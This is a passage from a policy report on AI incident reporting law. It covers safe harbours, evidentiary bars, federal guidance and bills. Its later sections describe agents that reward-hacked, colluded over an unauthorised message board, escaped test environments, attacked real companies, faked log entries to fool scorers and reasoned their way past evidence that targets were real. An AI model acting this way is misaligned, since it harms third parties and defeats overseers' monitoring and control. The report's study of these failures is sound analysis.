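These rulings make it hard for a report to be both legally required and privileged. Hospitals have responded by keeping two sets of records, a minimal one for the state and a candid one for the safety organisation.

It is unclear whether the privilege has led to more reporting or better care. Dixon and Frase (2024) conclude in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that reviews have consistently found little evidence that incident reporting has made patients safer, and expresses scepticism about copying aviation's methods. Harm is still common. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals in which 7% of admissions involved a preventable injury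 or other harm.

One problem is that staff may be more afraid of their superiors than of plaintiffs, and protecting reports from legal discovery does not address that fear. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* describes a survey in which 60% of trainee surgeons did not think staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone in authority did something unsafe, and only 20% thought those in authority were open to staff's concerns.

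Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found that English hospitals with more incident reports tended to face fewer legal claims. Reporting may not be the cause, since good management could lead to both. They advise against judging a hospital's safety by its number of reports, and a count of disclosed agent incidents is similarly weak evidence of which developer is safer.

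### What carries over to AI developers

Aviation's immunity protects a person who files a report from the regulator and, in Europe, from the employer as well, but it does not stop an injured passenger from suing an airline. *Current challenges and future perspectives for patient safety in surgery* overlooks this difference when it recommends the FAA's amnesty as a model for surgeons who fear malpractice suits. Proposals for an AI safe harbour that cite aviation make the same mistake if they would shield a company from lawsuits by the people it harmed, because the success of ASRS is not evidence for such a shield.

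The trade association for American airports has asked Congress to bar them from disclosing data from their safety programmes to most outsiders, according to AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About*. AVweb accepts that raw hazard reports may need protection but worries about accountability, because these airports are public bodies spending public money.

The aviation record applies best to near misses, where there is nobody to compensate. In the earlier example, the penalty for concealing a near miss had to exceed $99 million before a developer would gain by reporting it. If removing names and keeping the report out of court cut the added legal cost from $1 million to $10,000, a penalty of $990,000 would be enough, which is just within the maximum under California's AI law.

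Reports would be much harder to anonymise in AI, though. Thousands of pilots fly for dozens of airlines, and reports of missed altitudes are much alike. Only a handful of developers train the most advanced models, and a report that an agent had published malicious code on PyPI would identify Anthropic to anyone who followed the news. If an AI equivalent of NASA's reporting system removed the developer, the model and the test from a report, other developers might not learn enough to avoid the same fault.

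Developers also have less to learn from each other than airlines do. A corrected procedure at Las Vegas helps every pilot who lands there, whatever aircraft they fly. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran hacking tests in which agents unexpectedly reached the internet, so lessons about containment could help other developers even if lessons about one model's behaviour don't apply to another.

The choice of recipient is easier to copy. Illinois will send its incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue over them, much like asking pilots in 1975 to report to the FAA. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each. NASA's independence has not required separate funding, since the FAA pays, according to NASA slides (2021).

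An engineer at an AI company has no licence for a regulator to suspend, so a waiver of penalties would mean little to them. They would care more about keeping their job, so the European rule against retaliation by employers is a better model than the American waiver. The European rule would also apply without the company's consent.

Aviation has other ways to learn of incidents. A near collision usually involves two crews and a controller, any of whom may report it. Bond said that an observer or third party had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. Aircraft also carry equipment that warns of a possible collision, and operators must report some of these warnings to the NTSB. It received about 950 such reports in the first year, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB investigates independently of the FAA and cannot fine anyone. The equivalent for AI agents would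 be a rule requiring companies to send certain monitor alerts to an outside investigator automatically, before deciding what the alerts mean.

The hospital evidence is relevant to how a developer should respond after its agent harms someone. Hugging Face was in a similar position to the surgical patient. It already knew it had been attacked, so an explanation from OpenAI added little to the risk of a claim. Two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing, so Anthropic's disclosure alerted them to a claim they could bring. The apology studies suggest that an apology alone could make a lawsuit more likely in such a case. An offer to pay for the clean-up might prevent one.

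Such an offer would remove less of a developer's legal risk than a hospital's. A patient who accepts a settlement normally gives up the right to sue, which removes most of the hospital's risk. But even if OpenAI had paid Hugging Face everything it asked for in July, California could still have brought its own case in November.

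## Safe-harbour proposals for AI incidents

A safe harbour for AI incidents could mean any of five protections, which differ greatly in how much recourse they leave to people harmed by an agent. A law could exempt the developer's report from public-records requests, bar its use as evidence, or let the developer show privileged material to an authority without losing the privilege. It could also reduce regulators' fines or limit the damages that victims can claim. Most schemes proposed in 2025 and 2026 offer one or two of these protections, and some offer none.

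### One incident under five rules

Suppose an agent gets out of a developer's test environment and enters a payroll company's servers. It copies access keys and deletes part of a database, which costs the company $15 million. The company blames a failed disk. Three weeks later, the developer's engineers learn what happened from the transcript. They also find that staff had dismissed a monitor's alert during the run, and that another agent had used the same gap in March. The developer puts all of this in a report to a federal agency.

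If the law only exempts the report from public-records requests, a journalist cannot get it from the agency, but the payroll company can still sue and ask for the developer's own copy in discovery. The state laws on AI incidents give reports no protection beyond this exemption.

If the law bars the report as evidence, the company can sue but has to prove the dismissed alert and the March incident from other material, such as logs, messages and the engineers' testimony. A narrow bar excludes only the report itself, while a broad one would also exclude anything the company found by following it up, so a developer could keep its most damaging facts out of court by reporting them. American accident law takes the narrow approach. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, but plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual findings.

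Preserving privilege matters if the developer's lawyers commissioned an analysis. A company that shows such a document to an authority normally loses the privilege against everyone, because most American courts do not allow selective waiver. Congress made an exception for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against others. With a similar rule for AI, the agency would learn more, and the payroll company would be no worse off than if the developer had kept the analysis to itself.

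Lower fines cost the payroll company nothing, since only the state gives up money. But if the law capped damages at $2 million, the company would bear at least $13 million in losses itself.

| Protection | What the payroll company can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records requests | Sue, and obtain the developer's copy of the report | An easy way to learn about the incident |
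| Bar on the report as evidence | Sue, using logs, messages and testimony | The clearest account of what went wrong |
| Preserved privilege | Sue, using anything that was never privileged | Only the chance that the developer waives privilege by reporting |
| Lower fines | Sue, using the report | Nothing |
| Cap on damages, or immunity | Recover up to the cap, or nothing | Most or all of its compensation |

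Under every one of these rules the company still thinks its disk failed, unless the law also makes the developer tell it otherwise.

### SAFE, the industry's proposal

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, was a week old and had more than 120 members when it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses confidentially, notify affected organisations and look for control failures that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published on 4 August, presents it as a draft for public comment.

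The draft sets five deadlines, listed in a commentary by the AI company TinyFish. The last column applies them to the Hugging Face intrusion, counting from the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

| Step | Deadline | Date for the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisation | Immediately | 20 July |
| Notify exposed customers | 72 hours | 23 July |
| File a confidential report | 4 business days | 24 July |
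| Publish preliminary findings | 30 days | 19 August |
| Give the status of repairs | 90 days | 18 October |

OpenAI nearly met this timetable without SAFE. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and published its full technical report a week after the 30-day mark. The deadlines would have made more difference to the Philadelphia police, whom Anthropic told about the false tip one to two weeks after finding it.

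Participants would also have to preserve the operational record: prompts, traces, tool calls, credentials and human interventions. The interventions are probably the most dangerous part for a developer, because they would include decisions like the one in June to let OpenAI's test continue. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident but does not excuse the developer from reporting it. Anthropic had described that belief five days earlier in its account of the attack on PyPI users.

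SAFE offers very little protection in return, because a private exchange can promise confidentiality but cannot keep evidence out of court or waive a fine. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish correctly concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could request the same records that a company preserves for the exchange. Most of those records would be open to discovery anyway, but SAFE adds to a developer's exposure through a promise not to delete them and a written report that others can request.

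The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent and describes it as a system for analysing flight accidents, but the system's protection for pilots does not cover accidents. SAFE has less legal protection than NASA's system, although it needs more because it would accept reports of serious intrusions, where somebody has a legal claim.

Sharing through an exchange could also start a reporting deadline under another law. Slides from a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against designing information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If a developer tells SAFE that it thinks its agent deceived its staff, the developer may find it hard to argue later that it had no "reasonable belief" under New York's law.

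### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. It uses the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", and covers agents in training and testing.

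The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the operator. An event counts as a near miss if it presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

These definitions avoid many of the problems with California's because they don't require anyone to show harm, deception or catastrophic risk. The word "implicit" helps with cases like the Philadelphia tip, since lying to the police presumably broke an implicit policy. Anthropic could still argue that the agent was acting on instructions.

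The agencies treat an action as instructed if an adversary caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent read. This keeps ordinary hacking out of the definition, but it means a developer has to investigate the cause of an event before deciding whether it counts. The agencies also explain that cyber incident rules fit agents badly because the information or system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. The SEC's rule for listed companies has the same limitation.

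The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Companies do not have to follow any of these practices. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed.

The document is voluntary guidance, so it cannot reduce anybody's liability, and it may increase it. The agencies advise developers to restrict agents to an approved list of network addresses where possible, send other traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. Negligence claims had been difficult partly because nobody had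 settled what reasonable practice was. The payroll company's lawyers could now read the advice on misconfigurations to a jury and then point out that the developer had left the gap open since March.

### The White House instruction

The framework for advanced models that the White House presented to companies in early August included no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop*. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa forms, a White House AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement.

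At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the task force's 120-day clock started at that meeting, it runs out in mid-February 2027. As of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

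At its next reported meeting, on 12 November, the task force seems to have moved from threats towards leniency, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's news post, describes advice to federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents voluntarily. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a discussion of how to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Leniency for these operators would be a much smaller concession, because a bank fined for weak defences is the victim of the attack, while the developer is responsible for the agent that broke in.

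Even by Emergent's account, the advice concerns only federal regulators. It would not affect the cases OpenAI faces, which come from California, Alabama and a nonprofit. A task force cannot bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a developer's lawyers would have to assume that the offer reduces only a small part of D, the cost of disclosure.

### What Congress protected in 2022

Congress has already put most of these protections into one statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health and finance to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

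CIRCIA exempts the reports from federal and state public-records laws, and filing one does not waive any privilege. Governments may not use information obtained solely from a report to regulate the company, including through enforcement, unless they accept filings with CISA as meeting their own reporting rules. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report. Courts and regulators may not receive the report in evidence, and parties may not obtain it in discovery.

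The last protection also covers drafts and other records that a company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Everything else stays open to discovery, including logs, messages and alerts. The "sole purpose" condition excludes many records. In the payroll example, the engineers analysed the escape partly to repair the test environment, so their analysis would probably remain discoverable. The court in the Capital One case made a similar distinction for a document that had two purposes.

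A company gets these protections only if it reports. If it stays silent and CISA obtains the facts by subpoena, CISA can pass them to prosecutors and regulators. CIRCIA therefore gives companies a stronger incentive to report without affecting the claims of anyone the incident harmed.

The duty falls on the organisation whose systems were hit, so the payroll company might have to report but the developer generally would not. The duty takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack. EconoTimes described it in November as close to expiring.

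### Bills before Congress

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from damages when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the model's specification and a model card (a summary of the model's abilities and limits), and tell professionals about known failures. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

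The RISE Act would protect developers who provide documents about their product. It would not require them to report what an agent did, so it is not really an incident-reporting bill. The protection would apply only to claims by clients, so the payroll company, which is not a client, could still pursue its claim.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) sorts the options for handling agent harms into ordinary tort liability, immunity in return for measures such as audits and disclosure, and no-fault compensation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, doubts that immunity is worth granting in exchange for such measures. D'Souza's summary of Haykel's report, *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI*, gives its finding that current safe-harbour bills might not deliver meaningful governance in return for the immunity they grant. D'Souza also quotes Haykel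 as preferring to combine all three options.

No-fault compensation could make immunity more acceptable to victims. The United States has run such a scheme for childhood vaccines since 1988. A tax on each dose funds payments to injured people, who must apply to the scheme before they can sue the manufacturer. A similar fund might pay the payroll company without a long argument over the dismissed alert. But vaccine officials can count doses and keep a list of recognised injuries, whereas nobody knows how many agent incidents occur or what the next one will damage. The company would also have to know that an agent was responsible before it could apply.

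The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create federal rules on transparency, independent evaluation and serious-incident reporting, according to RadarFirst, a compliance software company. It would also override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, with exceptions that include general law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill would displace. The exception for general law probably preserves negligence claims, so a company harmed by an AI agent could still sue.

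The post also points out a drafting problem. The bill doesn't make its override of state laws conditional on the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency sections, perhaps as compelled speech, the states' laws would still be overridden, and developers in those states could have fewer duties than they do now.

At least one bill would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow federal claims for defective design and failure to warn. It would also restrict contract terms that waive those claims. These changes would help customers most. Product liability is an awkward fit for a stranger harmed in an internal test, because the developer has not sold anything. The White House's March proposals, by contrast, urged Congress to avoid "open-ended liability", SiliconANGLE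 (2026) reports.

| Bill | Protection for a reporting developer | Effect on the payroll company's claim | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | None for incident reports; immunity for some professional uses | None | Introduced in the Senate, June 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Fewer state duties | Probably none | Introduced in the House, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | None | Might add a federal claim | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |

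Congress appears to have passed none of these by the end of November 2026. Any that it does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Does protection weaken deterrence?

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, objects to liability safe harbours because nobody yet knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. It adds that a careful developer can already cite compliance with good practice as evidence of reasonable care. In its review of a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for developers' other obligations.

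Supporters reply that the law can protect firms for reporting an incident without shielding the conduct that led to it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* favours a safe harbour that covers liability arising from taking part in reporting, but not liability for the underlying harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving firms liability protection, or credit from regulators for good faith, when they disclose near misses, which usually leave nobody to compensate.

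The payroll example can test both positions. We assume the company has an 80% chance of winning its $15 million if it can use the report, and a 60% chance if it cannot. We also assume the developer faces $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and $3 million in fines. Without any protection, disclosure then has an expected cost to the developer of $20 million. If the developer stays silent and the incident surfaces, its expected cost is the same $20 million plus a penalty for concealment. The last two columns show how large that penalty must be for disclosure to cost less than silence.

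| Protection for those who report | Cost of disclosing | Company's expected recovery | Penalty needed if 10% likely to surface | Penalty needed if 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $12 million | $180 million | $20 million |
| Report barred as evidence | $17 million | $9 million | $150 million | $14 million |
| Fines waived | $17 million | $12 million | $150 million | $14 million |
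| Both of these | $14 million | $9 million | $120 million | $8 million |
| Damages capped at $2 million | $9.6 million | $1.6 million | $76 million | None |
| Immunity from damages | $8 million | Nothing | $60 million | None |

If the developer stays silent and the incident has a one in ten chance of surfacing, the company can expect to recover $1.2 million. Barring the report as evidence reduces the company's expected recovery by $3 million, but if the rule gets the developer to disclose, the company can still expect to recover $9 million. Under full immunity, it would recover less than if the developer had said nothing, though disclosure would at least let it change the stolen keys.

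The objection is therefore strong against immunity, because immunity takes away all of the victim's compensation. For a well-hidden incident, immunity makes disclosure pay only if combined with a $60 million penalty. When the chance of exposure is about even, immunity does make disclosure pay, but a bar on evidence with a $14 million penalty would too, and it would leave the victim most of its claim.

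Protection similarly strengthens deterrence when it leads a developer to disclose an incident it would otherwise have kept secret. With a $1 million penalty and a one in ten chance of exposure, a developer that stays silent expects an incident like this to cost it $2.1 million. If it discloses under a law that bars the report as evidence, the cost is $17 million, so it has far more reason to prevent the next escape. Protection weakens deterrence when the incident would have surfaced anyway, as at Hugging Face. There, barring the report as evidence cuts the expected cost from about $20 million to $17 million, and immunity cuts it to $8 million.

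These results assume that losing the report lowers the company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. For AI agents the true figure may be smaller, since the transcripts would remain available and another AI model could search them. The bar would then barely weaken victims' cases, but it would also give the developer little extra reason to report. Its main benefit might be a fuller report. After the Capital One ruling, lawyers told investigators to write nothing down, and a developer's lawyers would have less reason to do so if plaintiffs could not use the report.

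### Facts from somebody other than the developer

Victims can also lack facts because nobody has established what happened. This is the Centre for the Governance of AI's main complaint about current law. The research organisation's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety. The public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements.

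According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The reviews that followed were voluntary and limited in scope. They produced useful lessons but left important questions open.

OpenAI did not report the attack on RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that uncertainty about the scope of the Act's reporting duty may partly explain this. It recommends that regulators interpret the duty according to its purpose, and calls for stronger incentives for voluntary reporting. A safe harbour that also protected reports the law turned out not to require would give companies one less reason to wait for legal advice before reporting.

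An independent investigator could make a bar on the developer's report much easier to accept. If an outside body had the transcripts and published its factual findings, the payroll company could rely on an account that the developer's lawyers had not edited, and would hardly need the developer's version. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, as areas for future work, but neither amounts to an investigator with power to demand records.

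### Conditions on the protection

A legislator who accepted the case for protecting reports, but not conduct, might write a clause like this:

> Nobody may use an incident report as evidence against the developer that filed it, if the developer filed within 72 hours of discovering the incident, promptly told the owner of each affected system, and kept the agent's records. Records that exist for any other reason remain open to discovery.

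The deadline should apply to a short initial notice, and later updates should receive the same protection. NIST's workshop slides warn against timetables that leave no room for thorough analysis, and a developer that must explain everything in three days will either guess or write very little. Under a strict cut-off, a developer that realises on the fourth day that it should have reported also gains nothing by reporting on the fifth. It would be better to reduce the discount on fines with each day of delay, and to end the protection only when the victim or the press finds out independently.

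Unlike the report, the notice to the victim should be usable as evidence. Otherwise, the payroll company would hold a letter naming the intruder that it could not show to a court. The notice should contain only facts: the dates, the systems, the keys that the agent copied and the records it deleted. Sending it should not waive privilege over the analysis. In their paper on incident reporting, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a compatible approach, with the level of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the failure or for a court case. They would keep narrative text out of standardised reports to protect privacy, which may suit a public database but would leave an investigator without the sequence of events.

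SAFE's list is a good starting point for deciding which records to keep, and the developer should keep them for as long as somebody could still sue. The archive would attract attackers because it would hold customers' data and working credentials. The developer can reduce that danger by getting the victim to replace the credentials at once. A court could let each victim see only the parts of the transcript that concern its own systems.

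Recklessness is the hardest condition to write. If a finding of recklessness removed the bar on evidence, the developer could not know when it filed whether a court would later admit the report, and its lawyers would assume that it would. The exception would deter reporting less if it applied only to fines. A developer that ignored repeated warnings would then pay the full fine, and its victims could prove recklessness from alerts and messages that existed before the report. In the payroll case, the developer could lose its discount because of the dismissed alert and the unrepaired gap from March, but it would know from the day it filed that no plaintiff could read the report to a jury.

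## What published reports taught researchers about misaligned agents

Protecting incident reports is worthwhile only if people can learn from them. Researchers learned a good deal from the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published between July and September 2026, but mostly from the later, longer versions. Each company's first explanation of why its agents had misbehaved was incomplete or partly wrong, and each took more than a month to publish a better one.

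### From two models to 1,200 agents

In July, outsiders knew that two OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) listed them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model that OpenAI called "even more capable". Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported an apparent motive, which was to steal the answers to the test. One person quoted by Forlini wanted to know whether the "top-level agent" knew about the hacking, or whether its subagents had drifted away from its aims.

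METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. No single agent was in charge, although several assigned work to others. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unnamed research model.

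### Four patterns of behaviour

OpenAI explains the attack mainly through four patterns: reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication and a readiness to take up other agents' goals.

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the tester did not intend. In one training exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident.

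The models rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

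The test's creators think that 30–40% of its tasks, or at least 269, are impossible to solve in the intended way. If they are right, models had passed at least 71 of these tasks. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer, so some of those passes may have been undetected cheating.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool and believes they extended this behaviour to unapproved channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

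Agents also adopted goals they found on the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Before the attack, some had risked failing their own tests by running experiments so that other agents could learn how the scoring worked.

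The 90% figure applies only to agents already on the board, most of which were there because they were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, about 6% joined the board and 3.5% took part in the attack. At least one agent refused. The page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong includes that agent's reasoning, which called another agent's activity malicious.

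### Where the investigators differed

OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the expected answers. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and they expected a second check of how they had obtained each answer. They were trying to find clues about that check at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not using a second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

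These explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents wanted the answers, developers should store them more securely. If METR is right, tighter security would have done little good, and it would be more useful to remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to stop.

The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents altered their own records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR examined. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

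The faked entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Investigators in both cases concluded that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Even so, a law that requires developers to hand over transcripts should also require a log that the agent cannot change.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident an "outlier scenario". The combination of events may have been rare, but OpenAI's own review found two of its elements, cheating and improvised communication, in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, by the time METR called for those investigations, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

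### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic blamed Claude's intrusions mainly on the misconfigured test environment, and thought Claude had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real.

By September, Anthropic had also identified two faults in the models themselves. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

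The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package on PyPI. Researchers took the responses the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence that a system was real only about 1% of the time.

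Researchers then altered the transcripts and let the models continue from the altered point, to see which changes would have stopped them.

| Change to the transcript | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Added signs that the system was real | Mythos 5 | It said the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
| Added a plain statement that the system was on the live internet | Mythos 5 | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
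| Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Mythos 5 | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Added a record showing a long-established business | Opus 4.7 | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record |
| Added a notice that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | The rate fell to 23%, mostly harmless reading |
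| Added an explicit ban from the operator | Opus 4.7 | The rate fell to zero |

Mythos 5 could acknowledge that a system might be real without changing what it did, whereas Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but acted on the assumption that it had permission to attack. A clear statement of what it was allowed to access would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, while a warning that the internet was real would have had almost no effect.

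The hopeful sign from July also looked weaker when researchers replayed the moment at which the newest model had stopped. It backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when researchers gave it an approved way to abandon the task, it always abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. In the January intrusion, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it.

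In Anthropic's simulated version of the faulty test, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and both rates are much lower than that of the older Mythos 5. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are also older, took such actions in only 21% and 22% of runs, so the newer models were not clearly safer than their predecessors on this test. The newer models did better on a separate test of whether models try to escape their environment, where Mythos 5.1 never tried and Opus 4.7 tried in 48% of runs.

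The newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Their behaviour is therefore less worrying than an attack on a real company would be.

The most legally awkward passage describes how Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one version included exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. Anthropic now says this was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A claimant in a product liability case could argue that the rejected version was a safer design that Anthropic had already built. But this is also one of the more useful findings for other developers.

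Anthropic also released the transcript of the PyPI attack. Readers can use it to check whether the company quoted Claude fairly and to count how many times Claude noticed it was on the real internet. They can also show the same evidence to other models. They cannot repeat Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity without access to the model, though Anthropic considers those results inconclusive. Anthropic withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the victims, so the public has to rely on the company's account of what Opus 4.7 did.

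### What an explanation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

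Three things contributed to the PyPI attack: the open internet connection (a contextual factor), the misreading of evidence (a cognitive error), and the choice of training exercises (a system factor). Anthropic's July account dealt mainly with the connection. A developer that considered only the connection would have fixed it without changing the model.

To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and details of the agent's tools. Investigators also need to know how long the developer took to notice the misbehaviour and whether anything similar had happened before. The table shows what this kind of information revealed in the 2026 cases.

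| Information | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and incentives | OpenAI's agents faced tasks they could not pass honestly; Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to search |
| Safeguards in place | Both companies had left off their usual filters against hacking |
| Logs | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had switched to the attack within hours |
| Recorded reasoning | Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company |
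| Time to detection | Eight days at OpenAI, and up to eight months at Anthropic |
| Earlier similar events | OpenAI's agents had been using message boards since May |

California's reporting form does not specifically ask for any of this. The EU's Code of Practice requires a root-cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues, commenting on a draft, noted that the EU had not explained how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

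Anthropic published its second explanation 47 days after it found the first three incidents. If a law had required it to state a cause within 15 days, it would probably in good faith have given the account it later withdrew.

### How much outsiders could check

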